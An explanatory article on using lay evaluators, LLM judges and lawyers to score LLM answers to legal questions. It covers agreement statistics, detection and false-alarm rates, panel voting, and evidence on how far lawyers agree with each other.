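# Lay evaluators in place of lawyers for scoring LLM answers to legal questions

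## Why are non-lawyers asked to score legal answers?

Legal question answering means giving a written answer to a question about the law or about a legal document. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do this for law firms, businesses and members of the public. Researchers need people to score the answers to find out how good they are. Lawyers are the natural choice, but they are expensive and one study can easily produce thousands of answers, so researchers often turn to law students, hired annotators or ordinary users. A *lay evaluator* is a person without legal training who scores legal answers. A *legal expert* is a qualified lawyer or law professor. Whether lay evaluators can replace legal experts depends a good deal on what they are asked to judge.

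### One question, several things to score

New York City launched a chatbot in the autumn of 2023 to help business owners look up city rules. Reporters from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, asked it whether landlords have to accept tenants on rental assistance, and Quartz printed the reply: "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." That is wrong because the city has, with some exceptions, banned discrimination based on lawful source of income, which includes rental assistance, since 2008. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) lists other wrong replies, such as that businesses may take workers' tips or refuse cash. The bot stayed online until a new city administration removed it in February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

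An evaluator could score the rental reply on at least five criteria: correctness, relevance, clarity, completeness and whether it is safe to act on. The reply is clear and answers the question directly, but it is wrong. It is also incomplete, since a full answer would give the rule and its exceptions, and unsafe, because a landlord who followed it could break the law. A lay evaluator can judge relevance and clarity just by reading the reply, but can't detect the error from its wording.

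An answer's score depends on what the evaluator is asked to judge, and even "correct" needs a definition. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, counts an answer as correct if everything in it is accurate and relevant, even when it covers only part of the question. It labels separately whether the cited sources support the answer. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), instead splits answers into single assertions and labels each one. Its example is the question "What are the payment terms?" about a services contract. The generated answer contains two correct assertions (a schedule in another document sets the terms, and invoices fall due after 45 days) and one irrelevant one (an order form may set different terms). It omits that the supplier may suspend services over late payment. Correctness is the share of correct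 assertions among the correct and incorrect ones, so the answer scores 2/2. Completeness is the share of correct assertions among the correct and missing ones, which gives 2/3.

### Why word counts do not settle it

The cheapest way to score an answer is with an automatic measure, which needs no evaluator. Two standard measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that a generated answer shares with a *reference answer* written or approved by an expert. Suppose the reference answer to the rental question is "Yes, landlords are required to accept tenants on rental assistance." The chatbot's reply has eleven words, the reference has ten, and they have nine in common. The simplest version of ROUGE takes the harmonic mean of 9/11 and 9/10, so the reply scores 18/21, or 0.86 out of 1, even though it states the opposite of the law. A correct answer, "Refusing a voucher is unlawful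 discrimination in the city," scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

These metrics mostly show the same weakness on real data. On questions about contracts, Enguehard and colleagues found that BLEU and ROUGE had correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 with legal experts' scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. BERTScore, which compares learned representations of words and so gives credit for paraphrase, did no better. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, reports correlations of 0.13 to 0.21 between ROUGE and expert scores on legal summaries. It also reports a case where the model with the highest ROUGE score produced the most unsupported citations.

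*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, is a counterexample. BLEU and ROUGE correlated at about 0.7 with the average grade that human reviewers gave to 45 solutions. One plausible reason is that such solutions are long and work through an expected list of issues, so a solution that covers more issues also repeats more of the reference's vocabulary. That would make overlap a passable guide to coverage in long exam answers, but it would still miss a "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

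Many studies now use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores the answers of language models, but people still have to supply the *reference standard*, the judgement used to check all other scores. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) relies on LLM judges for legal quality and treats BLEU and ROUGE as supporting signals, because they measure resemblance to a reference answer and not legal validity. A team of legal experts then scored a subset of the answers blind to see how far the automatic scores could be trusted.

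### What a lawyer's score costs

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full account of what it costs to use lawyers. In about 242 hours, 51 practising lawyers made 3,069 judgements of generated work products for 30 legal tasks. The paper values the time of lawyers at two large US firms at $1,000 an hour and the time of those recruited through Snorkel AI, a data company, at $125. The total is about $48,500, or some $1,600 per task and $16 per judgement. This is an imputed value that nobody actually paid, and much of the work was pro bono. The total implies that the large-firm lawyers supplied only about 21 of the hours. If every hour were valued at $1,000, the total would be roughly $242,000.

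Other projects pay much less. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, reports the equivalent of $40 to $60 an hour for legal experts and $25 to $40 for annotators with legal training. Lawyers' pay therefore varies widely between projects, and country and seniority probably explain much of the variation.

The number of answers to score is also a problem. In the Colombian benchmark, 15 models each answered 737 open questions, producing 11,055 answers. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench* took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one output against a list of criteria. At that pace, scoring every Colombian answer once would take about 870 hours and cost close to $109,000 at $125 an hour, or $44,000 at $50. The estimate may well be high, since many of the *JudgmentBench* outputs are long memos and charts. But it covers only one opinion per answer, which cannot show whether a second lawyer would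 have agreed. The experts in *Nyay-Darpan* (2025), a study of Indian consumer law, had so little time that they scored each model's 150 summaries only once, so the study has no figure for agreement between them.

### The people in between, and the formats they use

Legal knowledge varies among both non-lawyers and lawyers. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, are usually lay evaluators with practice in following instructions. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests language models, know how such models fail but usually don't know the law. Law students know the vocabulary and some of the method. Paralegals, who support lawyers but aren't qualified as lawyers, may know one kind of document or procedure very well. Qualified lawyers differ in whether they specialize in the area of the question.

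Published descriptions often blur the distinction between lawyers and lay evaluators. *LegalWorld* (2026) used 217 "legal-background evaluators", recruited through Chinese law courses and legal clinics, who reported that they were enrolled in a law programme or had completed some legal coursework. The two evaluators in *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) were graduate students with legal training but were not practising attorneys. *KoBLEX* (2025), on Korean statutes, had "in-house annotators" rate the accuracy of legal interpretation, a label that doesn't specify their training.

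Whether a lawyer specializes in the subject of the question may matter too, though the best evidence comes from outside law. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared annotators with expertise near the topic of a long research answer (near-experts) with those whose expertise matched it closely (deep experts). Agreement with an automatic evaluation of the answer's relevance was 43.3% for near-experts and 54.7% for deep experts. Near-experts also deferred to the model more often when they disagreed with it. A tax lawyer scoring an answer about employment law may be in a similar position. *JudgmentBench* let its lawyers skip tasks outside their field.

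The evaluator also needs a format:

- An *absolute score* puts one answer on a scale, say 1 to 5 for accuracy.
- In a *pairwise comparison* the evaluator sees two answers and picks the better one.
- A *rubric* is a list of criteria, set in advance, against which an answer earns or loses points.
- In a *comparison with a reference answer* the evaluator checks the generated answer against an expert's.

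*Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2024) uses an LLM judge to check whether generated answers contradict reference answers. Law professors and law students wrote the reference answers, applying Canadian law to real questions from an online forum. One person asks how to get back the family dog, which the father took during a divorce. The reference answer explains that dogs are personal property in Ontario and that a court will consider ownership papers, who can best care for the animal and who paid for it. A generated answer fails if it contradicts this, but it can pass without mentioning ownership papers.

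Scoring formats differ in how long they take. The *JudgmentBench* lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to make a pairwise choice, less than half the time they needed to score with a rubric, and the pairwise choices also recovered the intended order of quality better. Writing a rubric takes time too, and Nagl cites about three expert hours per task for one Chinese benchmark. The choice of format can also change the result. In the Vietnamese study, two formats for collecting human judgements ranked the same four systems differently.

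### Agreement, and what it is worth

*Reliability* is how consistently evaluators of the same kind score the same answer. *Validity* is how well a score supports the conclusion drawn from it, for example that an answer is legally correct.

The simplest sign of reliability is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which two evaluators give the same mark. It flatters evaluators when most answers deserve the same mark, because two people who say "correct" nearly every time will agree nearly every time. *Kappa* subtracts the agreement that one would expect by chance:

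$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected if each evaluator handed out the same number of each mark at random. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose evaluators A and B each mark 100 answers:

| | B: correct | B: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A: correct** | 84 | 6 |
| **A: wrong** | 6 | 4 |

They agree on 88 answers, so $p_o$ is 0.88. Each marks 90 answers correct and 10 wrong, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. This is much less impressive than 88% agreement because, as the table shows, B marks only four of A's ten wrong answers as wrong. The hand-scoring in *Hallucination-Free?* had slightly lower percentage agreement, 85.4%, but a kappa of 0.77. The formula implies that chance agreement there was only about 37%. No threshold for a good kappa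 is generally accepted.

High reliability does not establish validity. Yang and colleagues warn that raters who agree may be relying on the same surface cues, which are only loosely tied to quality. In an extreme case of the rental question, a hundred readers who have never heard of the city's rule might all mark the chatbot's reply as correct.

### A hundred users rate "accuracy"

In *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had users judge legal answers in place of lawyers. Their system asks users for their location and any missing facts, then writes a legal analysis with suggestions. They invited 100 users to compare its output blind with that of GPT-4o and two commercial legal assistants, AI Lawyer and Callidus AI. Users scored accuracy and satisfaction from 1 to 5 and named the system they would rather use.

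| System | Preferred by | Accuracy (1 to 5) | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Legal Assistant | 90% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Callidus AI | 5% | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| AI Lawyer | 2% | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Yao and colleagues define accuracy as the degree to which a system gives correct or valid responses to the legal issues, which is a matter for a legal expert to judge. Yet they do not report who the 100 users were, whether any had legal training, which questions they saw, what they checked the answers against or how much they agreed with one another. The system was built because people who seek legal advice often lack legal knowledge, so one might guess that most of the users were lay people.

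The ratings show that the answers seemed much more accurate to these users. The users may have noticed a real difference, since law varies from place to place and an answer that accounts for location and missing facts is more likely to be right. But the 4.8 rating does not measure the share of answers that were legally correct, or show that GPT-4o made more legal errors. The accuracy and satisfaction ratings also rank the four systems in the same order. This would happen if users were more satisfied with legally better answers, but also if they judged answers to be more accurate because they liked them.

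### Document questions and outside-law questions

How much an evaluator's lack of legal training matters depends on where the answer can be found. A *document question* is one whose answer the evaluator can check in a supplied text, such as a contract. An *outside-law question* depends on law that is not in that text. The payment question is a document question, because anyone with the contract can check whether invoices fall due after 45 days. The questions about rental assistance and the dog are outside-law questions, so a lay evaluator who sees only the answer has nothing to check it against.

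Some document questions are hard. Enguehard and colleagues asked four lawyers how they review an answer. One compares it with the contract sentence by sentence, which a careful lay reader could do as well. Others look for gaps by searching the whole contract for related terms or by reading provisions and definitions together. A reader will notice the missing point about suspended services only if they think of suspension as part of "payment terms". The same contract can also prompt both kinds of question. Whether it limits the supplier's liability is a document question, but whether a court would enforce the limit depends on outside law.

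Giving lay evaluators the relevant law helps up to a point. The annotators in *KoBLEX* judged each response against the statutory provisions that came with the question, which turns much of the task into checking a document. But the supplied text may be the wrong one, because rules differ by jurisdiction, change over time and have exceptions. *Hallucination-Free?* describes an AI answer that cited a real case which no court had overturned. The answer relied on that case's description of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, an older decision that was no longer good law. A lay evaluator who followed the link would have found a real judgment, and would have needed to know that about *Casey* to mark the answer wrong.

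## When can a lay score stand in for a lawyer's score?

A study can still be sound if a lay evaluator misses the error in one answer, depending on how the researchers use the scores. Scores need to be more accurate for estimating what share of a system's answers is correct than for ranking systems, and more accurate still for judging a single answer.

Lay scores can be far too high and still show which of two legal chatbots gives more correct answers, as long as they are too high by about the same amount for both. If researchers want to publish the share of correct answers, such scores would inflate the figure, so the scores must be right on average or the researchers must know how far off they are. Judging a single answer, say before a law firm sends it to a client, is harder still because errors can't cancel out across answers. Nagl makes a similar point about exams: if every grade is three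 points too high, the grades still correlate perfectly with the right ones and rank the candidates correctly, but some people pass who should have failed.

Studies of automatic scoring suggest that ranking systems is easier than scoring individual answers. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, which covers science questions, automatic scores had a correlation of 0.40 with expert preferences when the task was to order six systems, but only 0.25 on individual answers. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, compared five LLM judges with the votes of users on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. The two best judges had kappas of only about 0.3 with individual votes, yet both ordered nine systems almost as the users did (a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.17 for the worst judge). None of this evidence concerns lay people scoring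 legal answers, and the Arena votes measure which answers users like, which may not be the correct ones.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Two rates describe an evaluator who marks answers as correct or wrong. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the evaluator marks as wrong. The *false alarm rate* is the share of correct answers that the evaluator marks as wrong. For both rates, the reference standard determines which answers count as correct or wrong, and that standard is uncertain where lawyers disagree.

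If 90 of 100 answers are correct, an evaluator who approves everything agrees with the expert on 90% of them but has a detection rate of zero. Kappa is also zero, because chance agreement is 90%. A second evaluator, with a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, agrees with the expert on 85.5 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, or 88.5% in total. Percentage agreement therefore ranks the second evaluator below the first, even though only the second finds any errors.

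*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from real data. Two judges screened 1,000 model responses for safety violations, which made up 8.3% of the set. The first judge caught 76% of the violations with a false alarm rate of 15%, and the second caught 57% with a false alarm rate of 8%. The second judge was right more often overall (90% against 85%) because nearly all of the responses were harmless and it raised fewer false alarms. Collot and colleagues prefer the first judge because it has a higher Youden's J, which is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate (0.61 against 0.49).

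Kappa can also mislead when errors are rare, because it depends on how common errors are as well as on the evaluator's skill. An evaluator who catches 90% of wrong answers and flags 5% of correct ones as wrong has a kappa of 0.85 if half the answers are wrong, 0.74 if 10% are wrong, and 0.25 if 1% are wrong. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) contains a legal example. Two annotators rated legal issues that a system had extracted from court judgments, and nearly all their ratings fell into one category. They agreed closely, yet kappa was unstable. On one of the scales, both annotators gave every issue a 5, which left some of the agreement statistics undefined.

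So a kappa means little unless the study also reports the share of wrong answers. The two rates are more informative, but the detection rate is hard to measure when errors are rare. If an evaluator catches three of the ten wrong answers in a set of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Researchers testing lay evaluators therefore need a set with many wrong answers, even if the systems under study rarely make mistakes.

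### How a gap of 10 points becomes 2.5

The two rates determine how good a system will look. If a share $c$ of its answers is really correct, the detection rate is $d$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then

$$\text{apparent share correct} = c(1-f) + (1-c)(1-d)$$

The first term counts the correct answers that the evaluator approves, and the second counts the wrong answers that slip through. With a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5% (figures chosen for illustration), two systems come out like this:

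| | Really correct | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Appears correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 90% | 85.5% | 7% | 92.5% |
| **System B** | 80% | 76% | 14% | 90% |

The two systems are in the right order, but the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 2.5. Collot and colleagues show that the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, here 0.25, provided that both rates are the same for both systems. The researchers therefore need many more answers to find the better system. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 200 answers per system if the gap were the true 10 points, but need about 2,000 when it is 2.5. Scoring the extra answers uses up much of what they saved by not hiring lawyers.

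These lay scores are much worse as estimates of the share of answers that are correct. A system that is always wrong would appear 70% correct, and a perfect one would appear 95% correct. The estimate is exactly right for a system that is 93.3% correct, because the number of correct answers marked wrong equals the number of wrong answers marked correct. So if researchers check their lay evaluators on one good system and find the total about right, they have learned little about how those evaluators would score a bad one. If they know the rates of both kinds of error, they can calculate the true share from the lay scores. They can estimate those rates by having lawyers score a sample of the answers.

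A lay evaluator who ranks two systems correctly may still be almost useless for deciding whether to rely on a single answer. An answer from System A has a 10% chance of being wrong before anyone checks it. If this evaluator approves it, the chance falls only to 7.6%. If the evaluator objects, the chance rises to 40%, so most objections are mistaken. Approval from the good evaluator in the kappa example, who catches 90% of errors, would lower the chance to 1.2%.

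### How the ranking can flip

All of this assumes that evaluators catch the same share of each system's errors, but there is no particular reason to expect this. One system might make obvious mistakes, such as answering a different question, while another misstates the law in fluent, confident prose.

Suppose that System B's errors are of the second kind, and evaluators catch only 10% of them. System B then appears 76% + 18% = 94% correct, while System A still appears 92.5% correct, so the worse system ranks higher. This happens whenever evaluators catch fewer than 17.5% of System B's errors. Collecting more lay scores would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

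Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an actual case of a reversed ranking, though with LLM judges and biology questions. One model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another, but two judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the better model (Youden's J of 0.09 and 0.18) than for the other (0.38 and 0.53). The mechanism differs from the one in the example above. The judges underrated the better model, which can only happen when they reject more correct answers than they accept wrong ones. Evaluators can therefore also reverse a ranking by rejecting correct answers, for instance if one system's correct answers look odd to them.

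For human evaluators, the closest evidence comes from machine translation. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) compared scores from crowd workers with those of professional translators, who marked errors under a detailed scheme. The groups ranked the systems quite differently, and many automatic metrics did better than the crowd workers. Because the groups also used different scoring methods, lack of training may not explain the whole difference. But *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) describes earlier work, covering 11 languages, in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professionals did and corrected very little. The suggested reason is that people without translation training may not notice subtle differences. Being equally lenient towards every system wouldn't change the ranking, but missing subtle mistakes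 could change it if some systems make more of them than others.

This can be hard to detect from lay scores alone. In the Arena study, Han and Kim drew repeated samples of up to 100 verdicts for each pair of systems. Three of the five judges failed to settle on the system users preferred in 6, 8 and 16 of the 23 pairs. Two judges from different companies often agreed with each other, but without the human votes, a researcher could not have known whether they agreed because they were right.

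### What more evaluators add

An obvious remedy is to ask several lay evaluators and take a majority vote. Suppose five people score each answer independently, and each has the same rates as before, 30% and 5%. The chance that at least three of them object to a wrong answer is

$$10(0.3)^3(0.7)^2 + 5(0.3)^4(0.7) + (0.3)^5 \approx 0.163$$

The majority catches about 16% of errors, roughly half as many as one evaluator working alone. The vote does remove nearly all the false alarms. Other rules for combining the same five opinions give very different results. The last column assumes that 10% of the answers are wrong:

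| Mark the answer wrong if ... | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Share of marked answers that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| one evaluator, working alone, objects | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| at least three of five object | 16% | 0.1% | 94% |
| at least two of five object | 47% | 2.3% | 70% |
| anyone of five objects | 83% | 23% | 29% |

With the majority rule, System A appears 98.3% correct and System B 96.6%, so the gap narrows further, to 1.6 points. Marking an answer as wrong if any evaluator objects catches most of the errors but also rejects nearly a quarter of the correct answers. That might be acceptable for choosing which answers a lawyer should read, but as a final score it would make System A look only 71% correct. Requiring two objections catches more errors and rejects fewer correct answers than relying on a single evaluator, so a study that collects five opinions and reports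 only the majority loses useful information.

The table is optimistic because it assumes independence. A detection rate of 30% could mean that each evaluator has a 30% chance of spotting any given error, or that everyone spots the same 30% of errors and no one spots the rest. In the second case, every rule has a detection rate of 30%, and adding evaluators would not raise it. False alarms can still be independent, since one person may dislike the tone of an answer and another may misread it. The "anyone objects" rule would then have a detection rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 23%, and the scores would barely distinguish good systems from bad ones. The second case seems more realistic for outside-law questions, where nobody on the panel knows the relevant legal rule.

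*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how independent LLM judges are of one another. Nine models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors overlapped so much that the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also gives a rough estimate for people, in which ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This estimate gives lay panels only limited support, because the correct label in these datasets is whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so an error that most people share, which is the kind that matters in law, counts as correct.

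### Condorcet's condition

The belief that majorities are wiser than individuals has a mathematical basis. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that if voters choose independently between two options and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the number of voters grows.

The evaluators in the example seem to qualify, as each judges about 88.5% of answers correctly. A majority vote of five is right slightly more often, at 91.5%, but catches only half as many errors as a single evaluator. A majority vote of 11 catches just 8% of errors. A very large panel would approve every answer and be right 90% of the time, like the evaluator who never objects.

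The theorem fails here because the votes are not independent in the sense it requires. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, explains that voters who never speak to each other can still err together if something affects them all. Here, the shared factor is whether the answer is wrong, since every evaluator is likely to misjudge a wrong answer. A later version of the theorem deals with this by setting a stricter condition for voters. In a criminal trial, each juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. For scoring legal answers, this means that each evaluator must catch more than half of the wrong answers, even if they are right about most answers overall.

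An average detection rate above half may not be enough, because some errors are harder to see than others. The entry gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but lie. People who judge most cases well may be wrong more often than not in these trials, and adding jurors then makes a correct verdict less likely. Lay evaluators may likewise be wrong more often than not about a fluent answer that cites a real but outdated case, and adding evaluators would then make the combined score less accurate.

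### Weighting evaluators by skill

A majority vote counts every evaluator equally, even though some are better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers, and applied the method to medical records. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each evaluator's error rates against that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

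The Dawid-Skene model is useful for legal answers because it can estimate the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately. If it recovered the rates in the example, it would estimate a 16% chance that an answer is wrong after one objection out of five and a 62% chance after two. It would therefore mark an answer as wrong after two objections, which is the best compromise in the table, whereas a majority vote would require three. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which error rates depended on the true category. With three annotators per item, the model recovered 88.1% of the labels, compared with 79.4% for majority voting.

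*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) explains that the model can also pick out a few experts from a crowd of people who are guessing. But it does worse than a simple majority vote when each person is good at only one type of item, because it gives most of the weight to specialists in one type and mislabels items of the other type. Someone who has worked in a letting agency may judge answers about tenancies well and answers about divorce badly, so a single skill rating would be misleading.

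Shared errors are a more basic problem, because the model learns only from the evaluators' agreement. Suppose four lay evaluators keep approving answers that misstate the notice period for ending a tenancy, and the fifth, who knows the rule, keeps objecting. The model would probably rate the answers as correct and estimate that the fifth evaluator often rejects correct answers, so it would give less weight to the one person who is right. In Kohli's sentence test, the Dawid-Skene model was slightly less accurate than majority voting (70.7% against 72.0%). Across four datasets, neither it nor a vote weighted by each judge's known accuracy closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The tenancy answers would need at least a few scores from someone outside the group who knows the law.

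## How far do lawyers agree with one another?

Researchers usually criticize lay scores for differing from a lawyer's, which is fair only if a second lawyer would have given roughly the same score as the first. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from law, but more of it concerns student exams and contract review than answers written by language models.

### Professors grading the same essays

The oldest figures come from *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (Klein and Hart, 1968). Sixteen American law schools set the same one-hour essay question in their final Contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded all 80 on a five-point scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.58, meaning that roughly 58% of the variation in grades came from differences between the answers and the rest came from the graders. The average of all the professors'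 grades had a reliability of 0.96.

Both figures describe the same grades. If one grader has reliability $r$, the average of $n$ such graders has reliability

$$R_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Nagl counts 17 professors where the original abstract implies 16, but with $r$ = 0.58 the formula gives 0.96 for either number. Klein and Hart took 0.58 as a sign of high agreement among the professors, while Nagl cites it as evidence that graders disagree. Both readings are reasonable. The professors clearly had some shared idea of a good answer, and Linn, Klein and Hart (1970), in *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades*, found that high grades went to essays that dealt with major issues and argued both sides. But when only one professor graded an essay, the grade depended partly on which professor it was.

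Two laymen also graded the essays, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons of lay people and legal experts on the same legal answers. Their average grade had a correlation of 0.63 with the professors' average. By the same reasoning as in the formula, one professor's grades should correlate at about 0.74 with the average of the others, and the average of two professors at about 0.84. So the two laymen together did somewhat worse than a single professor. Answer length alone correlated at 0.56 with the professors' average. Length combined with the student's score on the law school admission test correlated at 0.68, higher than the laymen's grades, though neither measure requires reading the essay. Students who knew more law probably wrote more. Length is likely to be a much poorer guide to the quality of generated answers, because a language model can write a long answer that gets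 the law wrong.

### German exam scripts

Hufeld (2024), in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("a different grade from every marking"), had 23 people mark scripts from a mock exam in administrative law at a Munich university. Nearly all had a law doctorate, were working on one, or had done well in a state law exam, though some may not have been qualified lawyers. Each marked ten of the 15 scripts, so every script received 15 or 16 grades. They had a model solution, but Hufeld deliberately gave no instructions on how to mark. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average.

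The range overstates how much graders typically disagree, because it depends only on the highest and lowest of 15 grades and tends to grow as graders are added. Hufeld also estimates that only 42% of grades would fall within one point of a script's average. If the grades follow a bell curve, both figures imply a standard deviation of a little under two points. Two graders picked at random would then differ by about two points on average, which is still enough to decide whether a borderline candidate passes.

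Clearer instructions seem to help graders agree. Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, studied a points scheme, which fixes how many points each part of the solution earns. According to Nagl's survey, grades spread over 5.25 points in a group of graders without the scheme and 2.94 points in a group with it. The two groups had different graders, which may explain some of the improvement.

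### Experts scoring generated answers

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of Swiss law exams, is closer to the present question because its experts scored answers written by language models. Three people with Swiss master's degrees in law, all of whom had finished or were working on doctorates, scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. They worked blind and independently after brief instructions. On average, two experts' scores correlated at 0.70 and differed by 1.95 points. Their weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was only 0.49.

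The correlation is higher than weighted kappa because it isn't affected by one expert scoring consistently more strictly than another. If one expert gives five answers 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1 but weighted kappa is only 0.5. The difference in strictness could change how the systems rank if the stricter expert happened to score mostly one system's answers.

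Other figures for generated answers also fall well short of full agreement. Nagl lists a kappa of 0.64 for US attorneys who checked legal research against yes-or-no criteria. In *JudgmentBench*, the lawyers who applied rubrics reached 0.44 on the paper's own measure of agreement.

### Contract review, and a perfect score

Agreement might be higher on contracts, since everyone can consult the same text. *MAUD* (Wang, Scardigli and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about merger agreements, which trained law students answered and experienced lawyers checked. The lawyers reported agreeing with about 80% of the students' annotations. This is their own estimate, because the project did not keep the records needed to calculate agreement, and it compares lawyers with students, not with other lawyers.

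A later check comes closer to that. A mergers lawyer from outside the project answered the questions in one of the hardest categories for ten contracts. The lawyer disagreed with only 3 of 440 final labels, and accepted those three after talking to the annotation team. Specialists can evidently agree very well when the questions are closed and the labels have already been through several rounds of review. The 99% figure overstates the agreement a little, though, because many of the questions in the dataset have one answer that is far more common than the others.

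Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024), in *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, compared three groups of people who checked ten procurement contracts against a list of standards. They measured consistency within each group with Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1:

| Group | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|
| Senior lawyers | 0.72 |
| Junior lawyers | 0.77 |
| Outsourced legal staff | 1.00 |

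The senior lawyers agreed with one another least, and the outsourced staff, who do routine legal work for other firms, agreed perfectly. But the outsourced staff all missed the same issues. They found only 82% of the issues that a majority of the senior lawyers had identified, and 67% when they also had to locate them in the contract.

Their agreement may simply mean that they followed the same routine or saw each other's work. Nagl cites evidence that second graders move towards a grade they have already seen. The senior lawyers may have disagreed because they noticed more ambiguities. The 82% is also less certain because the senior lawyers may have disagreed about some of the "missed" issues.

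### Why they disagree

Agreement is lowest on whether a plain-language version of an insurance clause keeps its legal meaning. In *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025), five law students rated 297 simplified excerpts from Quebec insurance forms on a scale from 1 to 10. They agreed 26% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance but allows more than two evaluators, was 0.10. The task is harder than it looks because a small change in wording can change the legal meaning. For example, replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" can do so because Quebec law treats a bicycle as a vehicle but not an automobile.

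Differences in severity explain part of this result. Two of the five students gave the lowest score much more often than the other three, and the highest score less often. If all the evaluators score some of the same answers, researchers can work out how far each evaluator's scores are above or below the rest and correct for the difference.

Vague instructions are another cause of disagreement that researchers can fix. Nagl describes a study of Thai bar exam essays in which the alpha for three examiners was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading rule was explicit. The Quebec students had a guide and a practice round, but they saw each excerpt without the rest of the contract and had to guess how other clauses might affect it.

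Lawyers sometimes disagree because the law itself is unsettled, and better instructions can't fix that. Two lawyers who read the same limit on liability may differ on whether a court would enforce it. Fan and colleagues found that LLM judges' scores differed most from the human scores on answers where the experts also disagreed with each other. The researchers attributed this to borderline legal questions.

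An answer may also be sound but differ from the one the grader expected. A grading guide from Goethe University Frankfurt warns that model solutions often contain only one possible route, and that a well-argued alternative can earn a good grade. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong. A grader who sticks rigidly to the model solution will therefore mark such answers too low and disagree with graders who accept them.

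Much less is known about lawyers who score answers outside their field, though the near-experts' results in the study of science questions suggest that the scorer's field matters. If a divorce lawyer who doesn't know the current rule on dismissal disagrees with an employment lawyer, the divorce lawyer has probably made a mistake, rather than formed a different legal opinion.

### What one lawyer's score is worth as a reference standard

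Imagine a perfect evaluator who always gives the grade that a huge panel of professors would give on average. Compared with a single professor from the 1968 experiment, even this evaluator would reach a correlation of only 0.76, the square root of 0.58. Larger panels raise the limit:

| Professors in the panel | Reliability of their average | Highest correlation a perfect evaluator could reach |
|---|---|---|
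| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Most of the gain comes from adding the second and third professors, so a panel of three is a sensible choice for essays like these, but it would not be enough for every task. If we take the Quebec students' 0.10 as the reliability of a single rater, the average of all five has a reliability of only about 0.36.

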